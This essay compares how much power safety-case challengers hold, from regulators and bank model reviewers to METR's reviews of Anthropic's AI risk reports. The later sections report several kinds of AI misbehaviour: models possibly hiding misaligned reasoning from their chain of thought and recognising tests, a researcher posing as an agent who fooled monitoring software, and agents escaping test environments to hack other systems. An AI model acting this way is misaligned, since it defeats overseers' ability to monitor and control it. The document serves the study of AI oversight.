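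The NTSB can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but its acceptance rates are high. In 2025 it closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable, which is an 88% acceptance rate for those two groups. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gave the board's long-run success rate as almost 82% when it had issued about 12,100 recommendations. It has now issued more than 15,800.

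They probably overstate it, though. Suppose recipients carry out 45 of 100 recommendations, refuse 5 and leave 50 open. The acceptance rate among closed recommendations is 90%, but recipients have carried out fewer than half of the 100. This may partly explain why the railway regulator's figure of 5 in 81, or 6%, is so different. The recipients also differ, and the journalism centre may have counted differently from the NTSB. An organisation that wants to know whether its challengers have any effect should count open objections as well as closed ones, and record how long they have been open.

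Even when only the challenger can close an objection, the challenger can be worn down. A recipient who keeps refusing can expect the NTSB to close the file eventually, because it can record an unacceptable closure when more correspondence wouldn't change the recipient's mind. The file then accurately shows the response as unacceptable, but the hazard is still there.

### Holds

A hold stops work unless somebody approves it. For example, a British nuclear licensee can't form its safety committee until ONR has approved the committee's terms of reference, so if ONR never answers, the licensee has no committee. Any later change to those terms also needs ONR's approval.

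ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) says that a project should have a satisfactory safety case before it begins certain stages, such as construction, commissioning and operation. ONR also expects the operator to agree with it which documents to submit when seeking permission for particular activities. The operator therefore has a reason to settle an objection raised before commissioning, because it still needs ONR's permission.

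A company can also give its internal challengers power over its decisions. In 2011 US bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the mathematical models banks use to price assets and measure risk. They asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Such challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the supervisors thought influence came from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. They also wanted control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use.

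Competence helps a challenger notice a fault, incentives affect whether they report it, and influence affects whether anyone acts on it. A bank can hire brilliant model reviewers, but they have little influence if traders can overrule them.

The usual way around a hold is to reclassify the objection, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle's lost foam in 2002. A less dramatic example comes from reviews of nuclear plants, where people sometimes overuse the label "documentation only" for peer reviewers' findings, according to a document that carries comments from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reviewers may have reported a missing document because they needed it to check something, and supplying it later doesn't settle whether what they wanted to check was right. One commenter proposed that reviewers who can't assess a technical requirement for lack of documents should record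 a finding against the requirement itself, and the NRC agreed.

People can also get around a hold with temporary exceptions, which they can renew for years. SR 11-7 allowed banks to use a model before its review was complete, but called for controls such as a review deadline and limits on the model's use.

A hold's effectiveness also depends on the judgment of the person who lifts it. The US aviation regulator's special conditions for the Boeing 787's battery were binding, but the regulator accepted an analysis based on one nail test.

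### Vetoes

A challenger with a veto can refuse outright. Condition 13 gives ONR a veto over the members of a licensee's safety committee, but not over designs. The licensee sends ONR the name, qualifications and experience of each person it appoints. If ONR notifies the licensee that it disagrees with an appointment, that person can't stay on the committee. The condition gives the licensee no right to keep the member by arguing that ONR is wrong.

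But the appointment takes effect first and stands unless ONR objects, whereas the terms of reference do not take effect until ONR approves them. So a veto is stronger than a hold once the challenger acts, but weaker if the challenger is busy, understaffed or unaware. An approver who expects to be short of time should ask for a rule that the project cannot proceed without their approval.

Giving a challenger too little information is an effective way to evade a veto. ONR would struggle to object to a committee member based on two lines about their career, and its guidance asks for enough detail to judge whether the person is suitable. A challenger with a veto over a safety case would similarly need the right to see test results and logs, because a refusal based on guesswork would be easy to attack.

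### A rule built into the argument

An organisation can also build a hold into the safety case. In Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby developed, each claim is true, false or "unsupported". A claim becomes unsupported as soon as somebody attaches an objection to it. So does every claim that depends on it, all the way to the top. A short version of the keypad's case has three levels:

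- **Top claim:** the medical device is acceptably safe for use in hospitals.
  - **Operator claim:** operators enter the settings they intend.
    - **Markings claim:** the keypad's markings are unambiguous.
    - **Confirmation claim:** the device displays each setting and asks the operator to confirm it.
  - **Delivery claim:** the device delivers the settings it receives.

Each claim needs all the claims directly beneath it. Suppose the evidence supports every claim, and then a challenger attaches the objection that the logs cover only trained staff. The markings claim becomes unsupported, followed by the operator claim and the top claim, before the challenger has had to persuade anybody. The objection doesn't affect the confirmation and delivery claims, so they keep their support.

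| What happens to the objection | Markings claim | Operator claim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody investigates it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An investigation can't settle it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| An investigation upholds it | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Evidence refutes it | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Someone accepts it as a residual doubt | Supported | Supported | Supported |
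| Someone marks it "addressed" by hand | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The second row puts the burden of proof on the author. In the method Barrett and colleagues describe, a claim stays unsupported if the investigation can neither refute nor uphold the objection. During Columbia's last flight, managers applied the opposite rule to the foam strike.

If an investigation upholds the objection, the author has to change the system or the argument, unless the doubt is small enough to accept. The markings claim doesn't become false, because weak logs don't prove that the markings are ambiguous. Even if the markings were ambiguous, Bloomfield and Rushby would call the operator claim unsupported rather than false, because operators might still enter the right settings with the help of the confirmation screen. A claim becomes false only when an investigation upholds an objection that states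 its exact opposite, such as "the markings are ambiguous".

The method also lets each side write an argument for its position and attack the other's if the author and the evaluators still can't agree about an objection. *Assurance 2.0* goes further and describes a "countercase", a complete safety case for the opposite of the top claim. Either approach would make it much harder to answer a serious objection with a single sentence in a spreadsheet.

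### Where the ritual gets back in

The last three rows of the table are identical, although they describe very different events. In the fourth row, the author produced a roster showing that untrained staff were in the logs, while in the sixth, someone clicked a button.

Refuting an objection in full can be tedious, so Bloomfield and Rushby let people who are satisfied that it fails explain why in a note, leave the formal refutation incomplete and use the button to mark the objection "addressed". That is reasonable for a complaint about an obsolete drawing. But if the author answers the keypad objection with the note "the trial followed the approved protocol", all three claims regain their support at once. The software applies its rules correctly and shows the argument as sound, which may reassure an approver more than the old spreadsheet did.

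Accepting a residual doubt can have the same effect. Bloomfield and Rushby grade such doubts as significant, minor or negligible, and ignore accepted doubts when judging whether the argument is sound. They require significant doubts to be removed or reduced but let minor ones stay if there aren't too many, and suggest that 10 might be acceptable but not 100. They add up the probabilities of the remaining doubts to get a cautious upper limit on the chance that the top claim is false. If each doubt has a 0.2% chance of being right, 10 of them add at most 2 percentage points and 100 add at most 20.

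Whoever grades the doubts therefore has considerable power. An author can restore the top claim without new evidence by grading the doubt about untrained staff as minor. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, for now, experts should assess the risks as best they can and document the result. They hope historical data will help later. Until then, the grade is a judgment that the author shouldn't make alone.

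They also expect evaluators to finish with a "sentencing statement", a signed judgment on whether the system is safe enough. The evaluator would explain in it, among other things, how they explored doubts and what evidence could have disproved the case. This would expose a lazy evaluator better than a signature alone. But evaluators aren't supposed to repeat the developers' work or examine every detail, so they could easily miss one badly marked objection among hundreds.

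Two changes would close most of this gap. The software could let only the challenger or another independent person mark an objection as addressed, and it could use a different colour for claims that depend on a manual mark or an accepted doubt. An approver with only an afternoon could then start with those claims. Neither change would help an organisation that didn't want to know about problems in its safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby concede, in discussing the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, that their methods can't work well without a genuine safety culture. They criticise the manufacturer for not following safety requirements, and describe the regulator's oversight as weak and possibly captured.

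### The case against binding power

The first objection to binding power is that it blurs responsibility. ONR wants a safety case to belong to the people directly responsible for safety, which is presumably one reason it keeps the safety committee advisory. If a committee had to sign off each decision, managers might treat its signature as proof that the plant was safe and stop asking whether it was. The committee would also find it awkward to criticise the plant's current state later, having approved it.

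This is a good argument against asking challengers to approve things, but a weaker one against letting them block things. A challenger who places a hold on the keypad claims only that nobody has shown the markings to be clear. The manufacturer still decides whether to run a trial, relabel the keys or abandon the product. The British arrangement also includes binding power. The committee advises, ONR can refuse, and the reporting duty links the committee's advice to that power. A company's advisory committee with no regulator behind it would be much weaker, even with identical terms of reference.

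A veto also gives authors a reason to choose mild challengers. Suppose a strict challenger raises the decisive objection to 80% of false claims and a mild one to 20%. If challengers can only advise, and the author acts on 30% of decisive objections, the strict challenger stops 24 false claims in 100. If the organisation introduces a veto and its authors respond by choosing the mild challenger, the review stops only 20. So whoever grants a veto should also take the choice of challenger away from the author, or at least let somebody else reject the author's choice, as ONR can with committee members.

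A third worry is that challengers will stay silent because the consequences of objecting are too serious. Someone who would readily write "have you considered untrained staff?" in a comment may hesitate if the comment delays a launch and costs the company millions. In the example above, though, a strict challenger with a veto would have to withhold 70% of their decisive objections before the review became worse than advice. If authors already acted on 60% of decisive objections, withholding just over 40% would be enough. Binding power can therefore help most where people currently ignore advice, but it may do harm where they already listen.

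Smaller penalties would also make people less reluctant to raise objections. For example, a challenger could restrict the keypad to trained staff instead of stopping all sales. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach also helps, because it encourages developers to raise doubts about their own case while they are still building it, when open objections are normal and nobody is waiting for a launch.

The fourth objection is that delay can hurt people. Suppose the new device would replace one that leads to 12 serious dosing errors a month. The new one would lead to 4 a month if its markings are clear and 20 if they aren't, and the approver is 90% sure that they are clear. On average the new device would lead to 5.6 errors a month, less than half as many as the old one. If hospitals will need the device for three years, and nobody would notice unclear markings in ordinary use, waiting for a trial that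 settles the question would reduce the expected number of errors only if the trial takes less than four months.

This argument is sound when the old system is worse than the new one, but authors may be tempted to use it when the only cost of delay is lost sales. The approver should ask for the figures. Often there is also a third option, where the manufacturer could sell to hospitals with trained staff while the trial runs. British nuclear sites can have a fast route for urgent safety proposals, which lets a licensee get advice from as many committee members as practicable without a formal meeting. ONR must approve the arrangements beforehand and expects the full committee to consider the proposal at the earliest opportunity. It also forbids using the route for operational or commercial convenience.

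### Do stronger rules lead to better outcomes?

The evidence doesn't settle this. A fair comparison would need similar organisations whose challengers had different powers, but the available figures come from bodies that differ in almost every other way. The NTSB's record shows that a challenger without binding power can achieve a lot. But the NTSB chooses its own subjects and publishes its findings after people have died, so its success is poor evidence that advice given privately before a launch would work.

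Complying with a strong rule doesn't guarantee a strong challenge either. ONR warns its inspectors that checking a licensee's arrangements under condition 13 won't necessarily show how effective the committee is. Seven qualified people can meet on schedule, send their minutes within 14 days and never say anything the licensee would want to reject, so the licensee has no rejected advice to report. ONR therefore suggests that inspectors also attend meetings and look for robust challenge there.

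For most organisations, the best choice is probably a hold that a named senior person can override in writing. The written reasons would go to the board or the regulator, and the challenger could add a comment. This leaves responsibility with the owner and allows a quick decision when delay is dangerous. Challengers may also speak more freely if they know the final decision isn't theirs.

Overrides can become a ritual too, as accepting risks did at NASA, so the board should count overrides. If managers override 2 holds out of 50, the board can read both explanations in full, but if they override 40, the challengers' findings are only advisory in practice.

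## Have outside challenges changed AI developers' safety decisions?

Outside reviewers have led AI developers to correct evidence and rewrite arguments, and have contributed to at least one change in how a company trains its models. The best-documented examples involve Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR has publicly criticised several of Anthropic's safety arguments, and Anthropic has revised some in response. But METR published those reviews when the models were already in use, so they could not have delayed the original launch.

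### Proposals and warnings

Barrett and colleagues propose challenging a safety case in three stages, by the team that wrote it, by the team's colleagues and by outsiders. They worry that developers who write a case for their own system will reason towards the answer they want. The team might start by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. It revises the case after each stage and records any objection it can't readily deal with as a residual doubt. The three stages don't settle who decides when the author rejects an objection.

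*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a red team, assigned to attack the developer's position, write a "risk case" for why the system is too dangerous. Decision-makers would then weigh it against the safety case. This differs from Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases, because the two documents would support opposite conclusions.

Some experts in a survey cited by Barrett and colleagues feared that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough external evaluation, but external evaluation can become one too. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared how organisations attacked their own AI systems to find faults, and found that the exercises differed in their purpose, participants and resulting decisions. It warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on security theatre. That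 was a fair description of red-teaming in 2024, when the practice was young. Developers and reviewers have since published enough of their disagreements to allow a more specific judgement.

### A question that changed the evidence

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was a rehearsal, since Anthropic (2025) had decided that Claude Opus 4, the report's main subject, was not capable enough for the company's policy to require such an argument.

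Anthropic asked for two reviews, one from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from METR. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic described METR as having no financial relationship with the company. METR saw an unredacted draft and the internal team's draft review, and could ask staff questions. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers.

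METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one exchange that actually tested Anthropic's claims. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Anthropic's argument relied partly on the model being unable to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. But a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out.

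Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The investigation would presumably have confirmed the first answer if it had been right, so METR's question had a good chance of exposing an error.

An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant objections and 17 minor ones, and the published version contained 3 and 9. Some of the objections in the published version were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more of the original ones than the totals suggest. Bowman and colleagues also said that working with both review teams had supported changes to training that were intended to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They might have made those changes anyway, but the changes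 are the clearest sign that the challenge affected more than the document.

Three significant objections from METR remained. It thought Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without writing them down, and might recognise when it was being tested. It also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR still agreed that the risk was low, as did the internal team, which disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues thought more time could have resolved some disagreements, but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus. METR published its review alongside the report, after Anthropic had checked the review and made no changes.

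### Objections that take longer to answer

In February 2026 Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, shortly after releasing the model. METR received its copy on 11 February and sent a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic supplied a revised report six days later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor objections that the revision resolved.

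Six significant objections remained unresolved. The two that Anthropic resolved were that its argument had concentrated on one stage of training as a source of misalignment and that it hadn't clearly stated what abilities sabotage would require. Most of the remaining six needed new research, such as finding out how often the model recognised a test and how well it could reason without writing anything down. Nobody could have done much of that research in six days, so a short timetable favours objections that the author can answer by rewriting. But one of the six would have been easy to answer, because METR only wanted Anthropic to add an assumption about how other AI developers used Claude.

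METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the fact that the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is some evidence of safety, but the people who decided to launch the model didn't have it.

METR (2026) recommended that readers start with its review of the original report and published both versions. That was good practice, because a review of only the revised report would not have shown what the challenge changed.

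### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

The next review shows how someone can correct a statement without fixing the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company's tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was an internal survey of 16 staff. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

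Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not called it unlikely, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

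METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes larger problems that remained. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so fifteen people who each put the chance at 49% would have produced the same result. Anthropic had also followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, which could move the total in only one direction. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure.

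METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after several months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An approver could reasonably accept the conclusion on those grounds, but the safety argument still failed its review because it needed evidence that Anthropic hadn't included.

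METR (2026) reports another challenge, in which one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard. An approver learns more from this than from a comment that the monitors might be weak, because it shows how somebody beat them and what would have stopped the attack.

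### More access, more redaction

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the models the company had on 15 July and included a review by its own AI model, Claude. METR reviewed two sections. The first review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

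Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

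The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than one about wording because developers use such thresholds to decide when they need stronger precautions.

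Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's findings on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. In the 2025 pilot, when METR's reviewers saw much less, METR had described the redactions as relatively small, so the public now has to take more on trust.

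### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR used a similar list of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it. METR also evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before deployment. An evaluation at that stage can still affect the launch, but a launch after a favourable result doesn't show whether an unfavourable one would have changed the decision.

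OpenAI gave a more detailed response to challengers in August 2025, when it released the gpt-oss models for anyone to download. Outside experts, including METR, had reviewed its method for testing how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided which recommendations to adopt, but its public model card listed those it had adopted and those it had declined, with reasons.

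METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint pilot with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR said that, except where noted, no company had redacted additional information important to its conclusions. Google's participation shows that it was willing to give an outsider some access, but not that an outsider's objection changed a Google launch.

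The table compares the reviews. The developers chose the reviewers, or agreed to work with them, in every case.

| Review | What reviewers saw | Main objection | What changed | What stayed disputed | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, some staff | The model might hide its reasoning | Evidence, argument and, in part, training | Whether the model recognises tests | Anthropic checked the text and changed nothing |
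| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Weak tests of alignment and ability | Argument and wording | Six significant objections | Anthropic could veto; METR rephrased one minor point |
| Anthropic, automated research, May 2026 | Report and supplementary evidence | A survey can't support the conclusion | Anthropic was to correct one survey result | Whether the evidence is adequate | Anthropic could veto; it made no redactions |
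| Anthropic, automated research, November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Models may have crossed a threshold | Unclear | Whether they had crossed it | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Method for testing misuse | Tests needed improvement | OpenAI adopted some recommendations | The recommendations it declined | OpenAI wrote the published list |
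| Joint pilot with Google and others, early 2026 | Information from four companies | AI agents might escape control | Unclear | Unclear | METR disclosed important redactions |

### Who can overrule a challenger?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, can overrule internal and external challengers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, internal experts write each risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two executives then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, receive the report and the internal feedback after that decision. They have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its own contribution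 to the risk is small because of other developers' models.

The policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, calls that threshold a very high bar. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. If METR thinks a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic disagrees, a review is compulsory only if the Trust requests one.

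Even a required review would probably come too late to affect the executives' decision. The board and the Trust normally see the report only after the executives have approved it, and reviewers get it within a week of them. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's review of the automated research section took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

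Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that it had not requested one by the August report. Anthropic must also share the full report with at least 200 employees, who can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. These rules make it harder to suppress an objection, but neither the employees nor the reviewers can delay a launch.

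Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and may ask outside experts for their opinions. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of its safety case before external launch and before some large internal deployments. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is adequate, so the review can constrain the team that built the model but not the company.

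### What can governments compel?

The US government has already shown that an outside body with binding power can take a model out of use. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with export controls, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These restrictions don't show that anyone had found a fault in a safety case.

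The European Commission's powers have a clearer link to safety. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so the challenger can be someone the developer didn't choose.

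But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch. The Commission has to intervene to block a model, which stays on sale while officials decide whether to investigate. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the first investigations may have to settle what the Commission can examine.

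### Is this challenge or ritual?

The best evidence that METR really challenges Anthropic is that it publishes conclusions the company probably doesn't welcome. METR has said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that a survey result was wrong and that models may have crossed a threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the first two conclusions while the company still had a veto. METR also questioned Anthropic's first answer about the chain of thought and found that the company had got a fact wrong.

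The evidence that these reviews are ritualized comes mainly from the rules governing them. Anthropic selects the reviewers, controls what they see and decides how to respond to their objections. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties could make a reviewer more lenient, though they haven't stopped METR from publishing criticisms.

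Anthropic can also change the standard. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold previously covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to cause harm and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give such people significant help but said they did not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat that concerned it, which may be true, but an outsider who objected under the old wording would now have to make a new argument.

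In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic more or less conceded his objections in several places in its August report but left its conclusions unchanged. He accepts many of the report's claims about current models and thinks Anthropic disclosed a lot that it could have kept to itself.

Reviewers can also miss a fault that nobody asks them to look for. US Representative Casar's office wrote to Anthropic about tests in which the company's models had acted against real systems. The first incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. So a competitor's disclosure, rather than a challenge to a risk report, prompted the search.

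Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These are staff opinions, and the report doesn't show that anyone raised them in a formal review or that managers overruled them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Unless a reviewer's finding led to it, a delay at either company wouldn't show that review had changed a safety decision.

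METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, so the public record doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR judged the risk to be high. METR's agreement also doesn't show how strict a reviewer it is, because any reviewer would have agreed if the risk really was low. The record shows that METR can get Anthropic to change its evidence and arguments, but its ability to change a launch decision hasn't been tested.

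Developers could make future cases easier to judge by publishing the date of each launch decision, the objections still open on that day and the name of whoever accepted them. Anthropic gives its board the internal feedback on each risk report, so it should already have much of this information.
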